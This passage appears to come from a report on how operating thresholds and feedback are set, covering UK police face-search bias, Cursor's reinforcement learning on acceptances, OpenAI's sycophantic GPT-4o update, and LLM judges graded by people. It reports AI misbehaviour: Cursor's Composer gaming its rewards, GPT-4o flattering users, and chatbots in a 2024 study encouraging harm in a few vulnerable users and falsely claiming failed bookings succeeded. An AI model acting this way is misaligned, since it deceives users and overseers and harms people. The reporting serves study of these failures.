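This rules out 0.85 and 0.90, which had hit rates of 97.4% and 91.9%. It fits 0.70 and 0.75, and possibly 0.80, where the hit rate rounds to 99.0%. The operational threshold is therefore probably 0.80 or lower, in the range where the test found large differences between groups. The higher threshold that police tried in 2024 is also secret, so its row in the table is unknown.

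The *Summary* describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". That description is defensible at a threshold of 0.80, where fewer than 3% of searches for people outside the database returned anyone, but it would be quite misleading at 0.75, where more than a third of such searches for Black women did.

### Why officers' feedback is one-sided

The officers involved can see that a search was useful when it leads to an arrest. If the threshold excludes the right person, they may see an empty list, which could also mean that the person isn't in the database. But the sudden fall in 2024 made it easy to blame the threshold.

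The harm from a wrong match is less visible to officers. An operator may need only a moment to reject a candidate, who will probably never learn of the search. If the operator accepts the wrong person, police may question that person without recording that the software was involved. Officers therefore have much more reason to report a drop in leads than a drop in the number of innocent people on their lists.

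Readers who used Robertson's document filters, by contrast, complained about a low threshold because it wasted their own time. In a police search, a false positive mostly harms someone other than the person running the search.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is weak evidence that the lower threshold is safe, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match, and the forces that wanted more leads were also the ones reporting any harm.

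A better comparison would have applied both thresholds to the same searches. For a random sample, operators could have judged the longer list from the lower threshold without knowing which candidates the higher one would remove. Investigators could later have recorded which candidates were the right person. Police could also have checked the operators by adding probe images of people whose identity they already knew. The results would have shown how many correct and how many wrong leads the higher threshold removed for each group. The NPCC could then have argued for a threshold using both numbers.

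### Differences between human reviewers

The government relies on human checks to prevent the software's bias from affecting investigations. The laboratory did not test those checks, so its results don't show how many false matches operators would have caught. Checking a match is harder than comparing two random faces because the software has already selected the most similar people from millions of images.

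People vary widely in their skill at this task. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which a team led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado Boulder gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgments of facial similarity with those of six algorithms. The people who scored highest on the test agreed most with the algorithms. For some algorithms, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

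Dobolyi said that an average person may not do better than a given model, and recommended measuring reviewers' ability as well as the software's. The study did not test how well police operators catch false matches. Agreement with an algorithm also doesn't show that a reviewer is right, because the two can make the same mistakes, and the reviewer won't correct those. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that any human check will be enough.

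A second check helps less if the second person knows the first one's answer. Suppose an operator and an investigator would each wrongly accept one in five lookalikes. If they judged independently, 4% of lookalikes would pass both checks. If the investigator accepted the operator's match without checking it half the time, and judged independently otherwise, 12% would pass. The investigator normally receives the image after the operator has confirmed a match, so the operator's answer is likely to have some influence. Hiding that answer and including a few similar faces would make the second opinion more independent.

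### Live recognition has a published threshold

The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* explains that police also use live facial recognition, which compares people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. Some forces publish the thresholds they use for this. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales.

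The National Physical Laboratory points out that each algorithm has its own scores, so thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. A threshold of 0.64 on one algorithm is not necessarily more lenient than 0.80 on another. Publishing the threshold is still useful, because outsiders can see when a force changes it and can look up tests of the same algorithm at that setting.

The Holyhead data also include the number of faces scanned and the number of incorrect alerts. Over three days in November 2025, the system scanned 2,038 faces, compared them with a watchlist of 1,942 people and produced no alerts. That is at most about 4 million comparisons. A single search of the national database makes about 19 million, so even an algorithm that rarely confuses two people has many more chances to do so.

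People also find out about false matches more easily in live recognition, because an officer may stop them within minutes. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime activist, says police in London detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him, and he is taking legal action against the Metropolitan Police. Live recognition therefore produces better evidence about false positives, but it still doesn't reveal wanted people who pass the camera without an alert. Essex Police paused live recognition after identifying potential problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

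### The inspectorate's findings

When the government published the test in December 2025, it had already asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, for an inspection. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that earlier in 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. HMICFRS's November 2026 report was much more critical of how police used these searches.

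According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their use of the technology, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Missing records make errors harder to correct because nobody can later count how often operators accepted a wrong candidate.

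UK police ran 291,341 retrospective face searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold rose in 2024. The threshold may have changed again, but police may also have used clearer images or searched a larger collection, and the two figures may not cover the same systems. Without a public record of the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold or the data changed.

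The inspectors also found that forces were keeping custody images they should have deleted. Computer Weekly reports that the High Court ruled against keeping such images in 2012, and that a former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that the database probably contained several million of them. Every additional image adds another chance of a false match, and some of the people who could be falsely matched should no longer be in the database.

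The data protection regulator found a similar contrast in its own audits, where forces complied with data protection rules more often for live recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator told forces to keep clearer records and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

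### A new algorithm and a new law

The replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, did much better on the same set of volunteers' photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no misses and no false positives at any threshold from 3052 to 3981, on the algorithm's own scale. With a threshold in this range, police would not have to choose between finding the right person and treating groups equally, at least with good photos.

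Outside the range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 2010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for people over 41. At 7727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. If poor CCTV images score lower than the test photos, forces may again ask for a lower threshold. Even with no false positives in roughly 3,900 searches, the true rate could be about one in 1,300, before allowing for the larger national database.

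In December 2025, the Home Office expected the new algorithm to begin operating in 2026. By November 2026, it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could begin introducing it in 2027. It described the algorithm as proven to be "without bias", but the test showed this only within the stated range of thresholds.

The same announcement promised a law on police use of facial recognition, a legal code of practice and an independent watchdog. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could seek an injunction to stop it using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the new body will take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles.

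Under these plans, police technologies will also need rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The announcement doesn't mention thresholds, but the requirement will mean little unless the tests cover the threshold police use. Otherwise a force could pass the tests at a threshold of 3500 and then search at 2010. A rule requiring a new test before any change to the threshold would have applied to both the increase and the reversal in 2024.

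## Language model products trained on users' acceptances and ratings

Developers of some products built on language models reward the model when users accept or like its output. Training on those rewards changes how readily the model makes a suggestion or disagrees with someone. These products have no single number to adjust, unlike the British police's face-search system. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used such rewards to get fewer unwanted suggestions. OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to ChatGPT's training, and withdrew the resulting model within days because it agreed with people far too readily.

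### Turning a keystroke into a reward

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. The editor can show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects many acceptances and rejections.

One way to use them is to build a separate filter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe one in GitHub Copilot, a rival product. It scored each possible suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions:

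1. The model responds to users' typing, with some randomness in what it does.
2. Each result earns a reward. In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
3. Training makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely.
4. Cursor releases the new version and collects reactions to it.

The method needs users' reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older version no longer give an unbiased estimate of how to improve the current one. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, so mistakes in the rewards could affect users the same day.

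Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Cursor did not publish the acceptance rates. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, and if the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept about 253 and reject 537, down from 750. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from fewer rejected suggestions, which helps people who find unwanted suggestions distracting.

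### The threshold that the rewards imply

If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold the rest. TREC's one-in-three rule for news stories came from the same kind of calculation. If an acceptance earns $a$, a rejection costs $b$ and showing nothing earns $c$, the threshold is

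$$p > \frac{b+c}{a+b}.$$

| Accepted | Rejected | Nothing shown | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| 1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 35% |

Doubling both the reward and the penalty does not change the threshold. Tripling only the penalty raises the threshold to 50%, and even a small reward for showing nothing raises it to 35%.

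Cursor's real rewards are more complicated and depend on a suggestion's size. If the reward for a long suggestion were 2.25 when accepted and still −0.25 when rejected, the threshold for long suggestions would be 10%. The model's estimate of the chance of acceptance can also be wrong, so its actual threshold may differ from the one calculated from the rewards.

Whether 25% is a sensible threshold depends on how much time a suggestion saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out a threshold from the programmer's time:

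$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to check} + \text{time spent waiting}}{\text{time to write the code by hand} - \text{time to edit the suggestion}}.$$

Suppose a suggestion takes 5 seconds to check and 1 second to appear, and the programmer would need 10 seconds to edit it or 40 seconds to write the code by hand. The threshold is then (5 + 1)/(40 − 10), or 20%. If writing the code by hand takes only 20 seconds, the threshold is 60%. No single threshold suits both cases, but Mozannar and colleagues could not predict these times well enough to use the formula directly, so they predicted only whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

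Researchers tested a filter for Copilot's suggestions on records from programmers at Microsoft. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. If programmers accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide 529, including 46 of the accepted ones. That would leave 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions, raising the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 38%. The researchers report 45.6%, which they call a likely overestimate. A company that tracked only this rate would see a large improvement, even though the filter had hidden a fifth of the suggestions programmers would have accepted.

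### What an acceptance leaves out

Pressing Tab to accept a code suggestion records that a programmer wanted the code at that moment, but the programmer may delete it a minute later or discover a bug in it months later. Copilot also recorded a rejection when the programmer simply kept typing, which might mean that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer was thinking about something else. In a small study of 21 programmers, a model predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy from the usage records alone, and with 84% accuracy when it was also given the programmers' own accounts of what they had been doing.

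Rewarding acceptance can also favour short suggestions, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to rank partial solutions to 164 programming problems. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, it ranked a fragment from the first fifth of the full solution highest for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, that fragment was a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, so some of this bias may have come from Copilot.

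GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub added a measure of how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early version of its new training produced completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those.

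Cursor later applied its method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor could release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In user trials, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. An edit that stays is better evidence of quality than a keystroke accepting a suggestion, though code with an unnoticed security flaw can stay for years.

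Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after staff noticed that Composer was making fewer edits. Cursor argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because real users complain when they don't get their work done. Those complaints help reveal missing edits, but they are less useful for catching mistakes that users don't notice.

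Tab has a related problem, because Cursor can't observe whether programmers would have accepted the suggestions that the model withheld. Randomness in training helps, much as Stripe's random releases did, because the model sometimes shows suggestions it would usually withhold. But it shows fewer of them as training makes it more likely to withhold them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy.

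OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, a candid answer might score higher than a flattering one on the primary signal (0.8 to 0.6) but lower on users' ratings (0.5 to 0.9).

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
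| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once ratings have more than a third of the weight. At 30%, the candid answer is only slightly ahead, so another small change could reverse the result, even if each change looked harmless alone. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data. OpenAI has not published the actual weighting.

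Before release, the new model did well in offline tests, which use prepared questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. The trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so it was a poor check on a model trained to earn good ratings, because flattery could improve results in both training and the trial.

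OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the system prompt that night. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds detail from interviews with employees. Users in the trial were more likely to return to the new version every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to that version, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

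The restored version, from late March, was also too agreeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Comparing each new version only with the one before can miss gradual drift. A reference set with questions that call for disagreement could have shown how far both versions had drifted.

### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

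OpenAI knew what it had added to the training, how the model had done in its tests and why it had released the model, but it was less certain what had caused the sycophancy. It called its explanation an "early assessment", and said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

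OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that it had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with a version trained the same way but without the new ratings signal. That comparison could have shown how much of the change came from the ratings.

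### Approval and correctness

Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound often can't tell whether the answer is right. If they give it a thumbs-up, OpenAI learns only that they liked it. For a checked correction, someone has to compare the answer with evidence or a stated standard and record what was wrong with it.

When users prefer the wrong answer, collecting more ratings does not correct the error. Suppose 60% of users approve when the chatbot praises a flawed plan, and 45% approve when it points out the flaw. A million ratings would measure the 15-point gap very precisely, but the praise would still score higher.

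Ratings can still help reviewers find mistakes. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so reviewers could start with those conversations, then audit a random sample of the rest, including some with a thumbs-up.

### Meta's test with heart reactions

Meta has measured the effects of training on approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart. They trained three versions of the chatbot with this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight of the heart reward. Users then got one of the three versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

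| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" per 100,000 | 720 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 replies, while about 2,080 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye". Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies with "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The trained chatbot therefore tried to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

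The reward model predicted users' approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and thought it was probably useful only for tone and style.

### When only a few users reward harm

A chatbot can earn a high average rating while treating a small group of users badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked for support with a problem such as drug use, and some gave higher ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions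 and encourage the behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice.

In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users rated that answer well. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced harmful behaviour in the support conversations, but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

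These users were artificial, and some were designed to reward bad advice, so the results don't show how often real ratings would have this effect. The results still show why a trial like OpenAI's could miss it. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 typical users would include about 70 such people, too few to affect the average much. The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT contributed to their condition.

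### How much of the agreement comes from ratings

Later research suggests that human preferences don't explain all sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. In the dataset with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the smallest effect, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points.

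People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a problem. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in a dataset designed to capture values from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The source of the ratings may therefore matter as much as their number.

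Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of memory, which OpenAI had been unsure about. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot can thus become more sycophantic without further training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that sycophancy can begin earlier, in the text and example answers a model learns from. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because none of these models were trained on live ratings from ChatGPT users.

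A small preference for agreement can still matter if training pushes hard on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that the initial direction of change depends on whether answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't. If a share $q$ of the model's answers endorse the belief, the relevant covariance is

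$$q(1-q)(\text{average reward for endorsing} - \text{average reward for not endorsing}).$$

With $q = 0.4$ and average rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, this is 0.024, which is positive, so training initially increases agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase. A developer would still have to distinguish false beliefs from true ones, or the penalty could also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

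### After the rollback

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates. In its first account, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not say it would stop training on thumbs ratings. Long-term satisfaction does not measure correctness either, and one obvious stand-in for it, how often users return, had been higher for the sycophantic version.

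GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. It was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A year later, OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to disagree when it should, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

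OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a later incident, a growing number of goblins in its models' metaphors, to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality rather than to users' ratings. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This is more direct evidence of a cause than OpenAI published about GPT-4o.

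The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's training data and explained that reusing models' answers as training data can reinforce such habits. This is a harmless-looking case of error amplification. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It had to add an instruction to its coding tool for GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning goblins.

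## Language model judges corrected by human graders

Users' ratings are poor evidence of whether an answer was right, so many companies have another language model check their product's answers. This model, usually called a judge, receives a conversation and a written criterion, such as "the agent followed the shop's returns policy", and gives a verdict. Some judges write a paragraph of reasoning first. A newer type, the decision model, returns only a probability for each possible verdict. An operator can compare these probabilities with a threshold, as with any other classifier's scores. People grade some of the same answers, and the operator uses their grades to correct the judge.

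### Changing the instructions, the examples or the threshold

The most direct way to correct a judge is to rewrite its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) did this using 540 outputs that its researchers had graded without seeing the judge's scores or which model had written each output. They revised the prompt repeatedly to bring the judge's verdicts closer to their own, then used another 108 graded outputs to check whether the new wording worked beyond the first 540.

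An operator can also add graded answers to the prompt as examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets, and in most cases results changed little beyond three to five examples. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), wrongly labelled examples lowered the score of Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, by 61 points, about eight times the gain from correct ones. Other models lost 21 to 41 points on the same items. It is therefore worth checking corrections a second time before adding them to a prompt.

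Moving the threshold is the correction that takes the least work, since the judge and its prompt stay the same. All three methods depend on graders knowing what they want.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work out what they want while they grade. They built a tool called EvalGen for developers who need automatic tests of a language model's outputs:

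1. GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language, and the developer edits them.
2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate tests, either as computer code or as instructions for a judge.
3. Meanwhile, the developer gives some outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. EvalGen selects the candidate test for each criterion that best matches those grades.

EvalGen measures how well a test matches human grades by taking the harmonic mean of the share of bad outputs it fails and the share of good outputs it passes. In one trial, Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs from a system that wrote product descriptions. The four tests it selected caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for nine tests from an earlier, fully automatic tool. Each set also failed 39% of the good descriptions, so both would have needed more work before anyone could rely on them.

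Nine professionals who built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied task was to extract the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets. As they graded, five participants wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns.

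Shankar and colleagues describe "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover those criteria through grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the tests matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.8.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. That seems plausible, but the study can't confirm it, since each session lasted at most 75 minutes and none of the tests went into use.

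### When failures become rare

Participants in the EvalGen study could often explain what had changed their minds. A grader's standard can also shift for reasons unrelated to the item being graded. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on how people judge a category as examples of it become rarer.

In the first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% from the 351st dot onwards. By the last 200 dots, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgments hardly changed.

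| Experiment | People | Items each judged | Share from the target category | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 dots | 50% to 6% | |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | 50% to 6% | A warning that blue dots would become rarer |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | 50% to 6% | Instructions, and for some a reward, to stay consistent |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | 50% to 6% | A sudden drop for some people |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | 6% to 50% | Blue dots became more common |
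| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | 50% to 6% | People judged whether a face was threatening |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | 33% to 4% | People judged whether a study was ethical |

Every time the target became rarer, people widened the category. In the last experiment, they rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones were scarce. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

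The third experiment is the most relevant to companies that hope to solve the problem with training. Telling people to stay consistent did not reduce the effect. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people reduced it by only about 30% on the researchers' statistical measure, compared with people given no such instructions.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many studies, mostly of visual search, find that people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to report one. In breast cancer screening, for example, cancer may be present in only 0.5% of images, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. People searching for a rare target also tend to give up sooner. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that the direction of the effect can depend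 partly on whether people learn after each answer if they were right.

Either effect could occur in grading. Deciding whether a reply is rude resembles judging an ambiguous dot, and graders often get no immediate feedback, so they may widen their idea of rudeness as rude replies become rare. Looking for one false statement in a long conversation is more like a visual search, so the greater risk is that graders miss it. A company would have to test its own graders to find out which effect occurs.

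### How a changed standard moves a threshold

Suppose graders grade the same 300 chatbot replies in January and again in June, without seeing their earlier grades. The language model judge's scores for them stay the same. A rule sets the threshold at the bottom of the lowest score band in which graders fail at least half the replies.

| Judge's score | Replies | Failed by graders in January | Failed by graders in June |
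|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 25 | 55 |

The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the judge flags 300 replies instead of 200. Recorded precision is 75% both times, so a manager who tracks precision would not notice the change. But only 175 of June's 300 flags (58%) are correct by January's standard.

Graders might change their standard because they have discovered a new kind of failure, as in the EvalGen study, or because they have seen fewer clear failures in their other work. The second can happen even if the chatbot stays the same. For example, graders will see far fewer failures if their company moves them from flagged replies to a random sample. Random audits are still the best way to find missed failures, but they could also change the graders' standard.

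Lowering the threshold could reinforce such a change, because it adds borderline replies to the review queue and makes clear failures a smaller share of what graders see. If graders respond by widening their idea of failure, they will uphold more of the borderline flags, and the rule may lower the threshold again. Levari and colleagues did not test a loop like this. A company could guard against it by adding known failures to the queue to keep their share steady, and excluding them when it calculates precision.

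Changing a standard is sometimes justified. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A grader is learning if their standard changes because they notice something relevant that the old criterion left out, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address. The grader can write down the new criterion, and other people can apply it to both old and new replies. If the same reply passes or fails depending on what came before it, and nobody can give a reason, the grading is inconsistent.

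Blind regrading shows that a standard has changed, but someone still has to decide which standard is better. The participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their expectations to fit what the model could do. Which rule is better depends on what the extracted names are for. Consistency alone doesn't settle the question either, since one participant in the EvalGen study twice failed an output only to match earlier grades, not because they thought it was bad.

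When the new standard is better, the company should regrade its old examples before resetting the threshold, because a threshold fitted to a mixture of old and new grades may match neither standard.

### Meta's system for checking business agents

A company that uses a judge for years needs a routine for finding these changes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes one at Meta, for chatbots that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Small judges each answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot followed the business's procedures. Fixed rules combine their verdicts to decide whether the chatbot failed or the business had not supplied the necessary information.

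1. The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. The reviewer does not see the judge's verdict.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the final label.
3. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides.
4. Top graders audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them.
5. Depending on the cause of a disagreement, Meta corrects the reviewer, rewrites the guidelines or improves the judge.

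Meta adds the settled cases to a reference set, which it keeps updating because products and guidelines change. It tests reviewers on this set and hides some of the items in their ordinary work. It tests new versions of the judge on a separate set that does not change. If accuracy falls too far, an alarm prompts an investigation of both the reviewers and the judge.

Luo and Gao's main measure is the net detection rate, which is recall minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If the true share of failures is $p$, the share the judge reports is on average

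$$\text{false positive rate} + \text{net detection rate} \times p.$$

Suppose a judge has a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 10%, so its net detection rate is 0.55. If engineers cut the true failure rate from 20% to 10%, the rate the judge reports falls from 21% to 15.5%, a drop of only 5.5 points. If the net detection rate were zero, the reported rate would not change.

| Audit | Failures by the agent | Missing business information |
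|---|---|---|
| First | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human comparison at the last audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The judge was no better than chance at detecting the agent's failures, although measurements of its separate parts had looked acceptable. It had been in use for more than a year before the first audit.

Combining people and the judge also appeared to improve accuracy. The judge alone was right 75.6% of the time about whether one agent had completed the customer's task, compared with 67.9% for people alone and 82.1% for the combined process. For a second agent, the judge and people were each right 75.0% of the time, and the combined process 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

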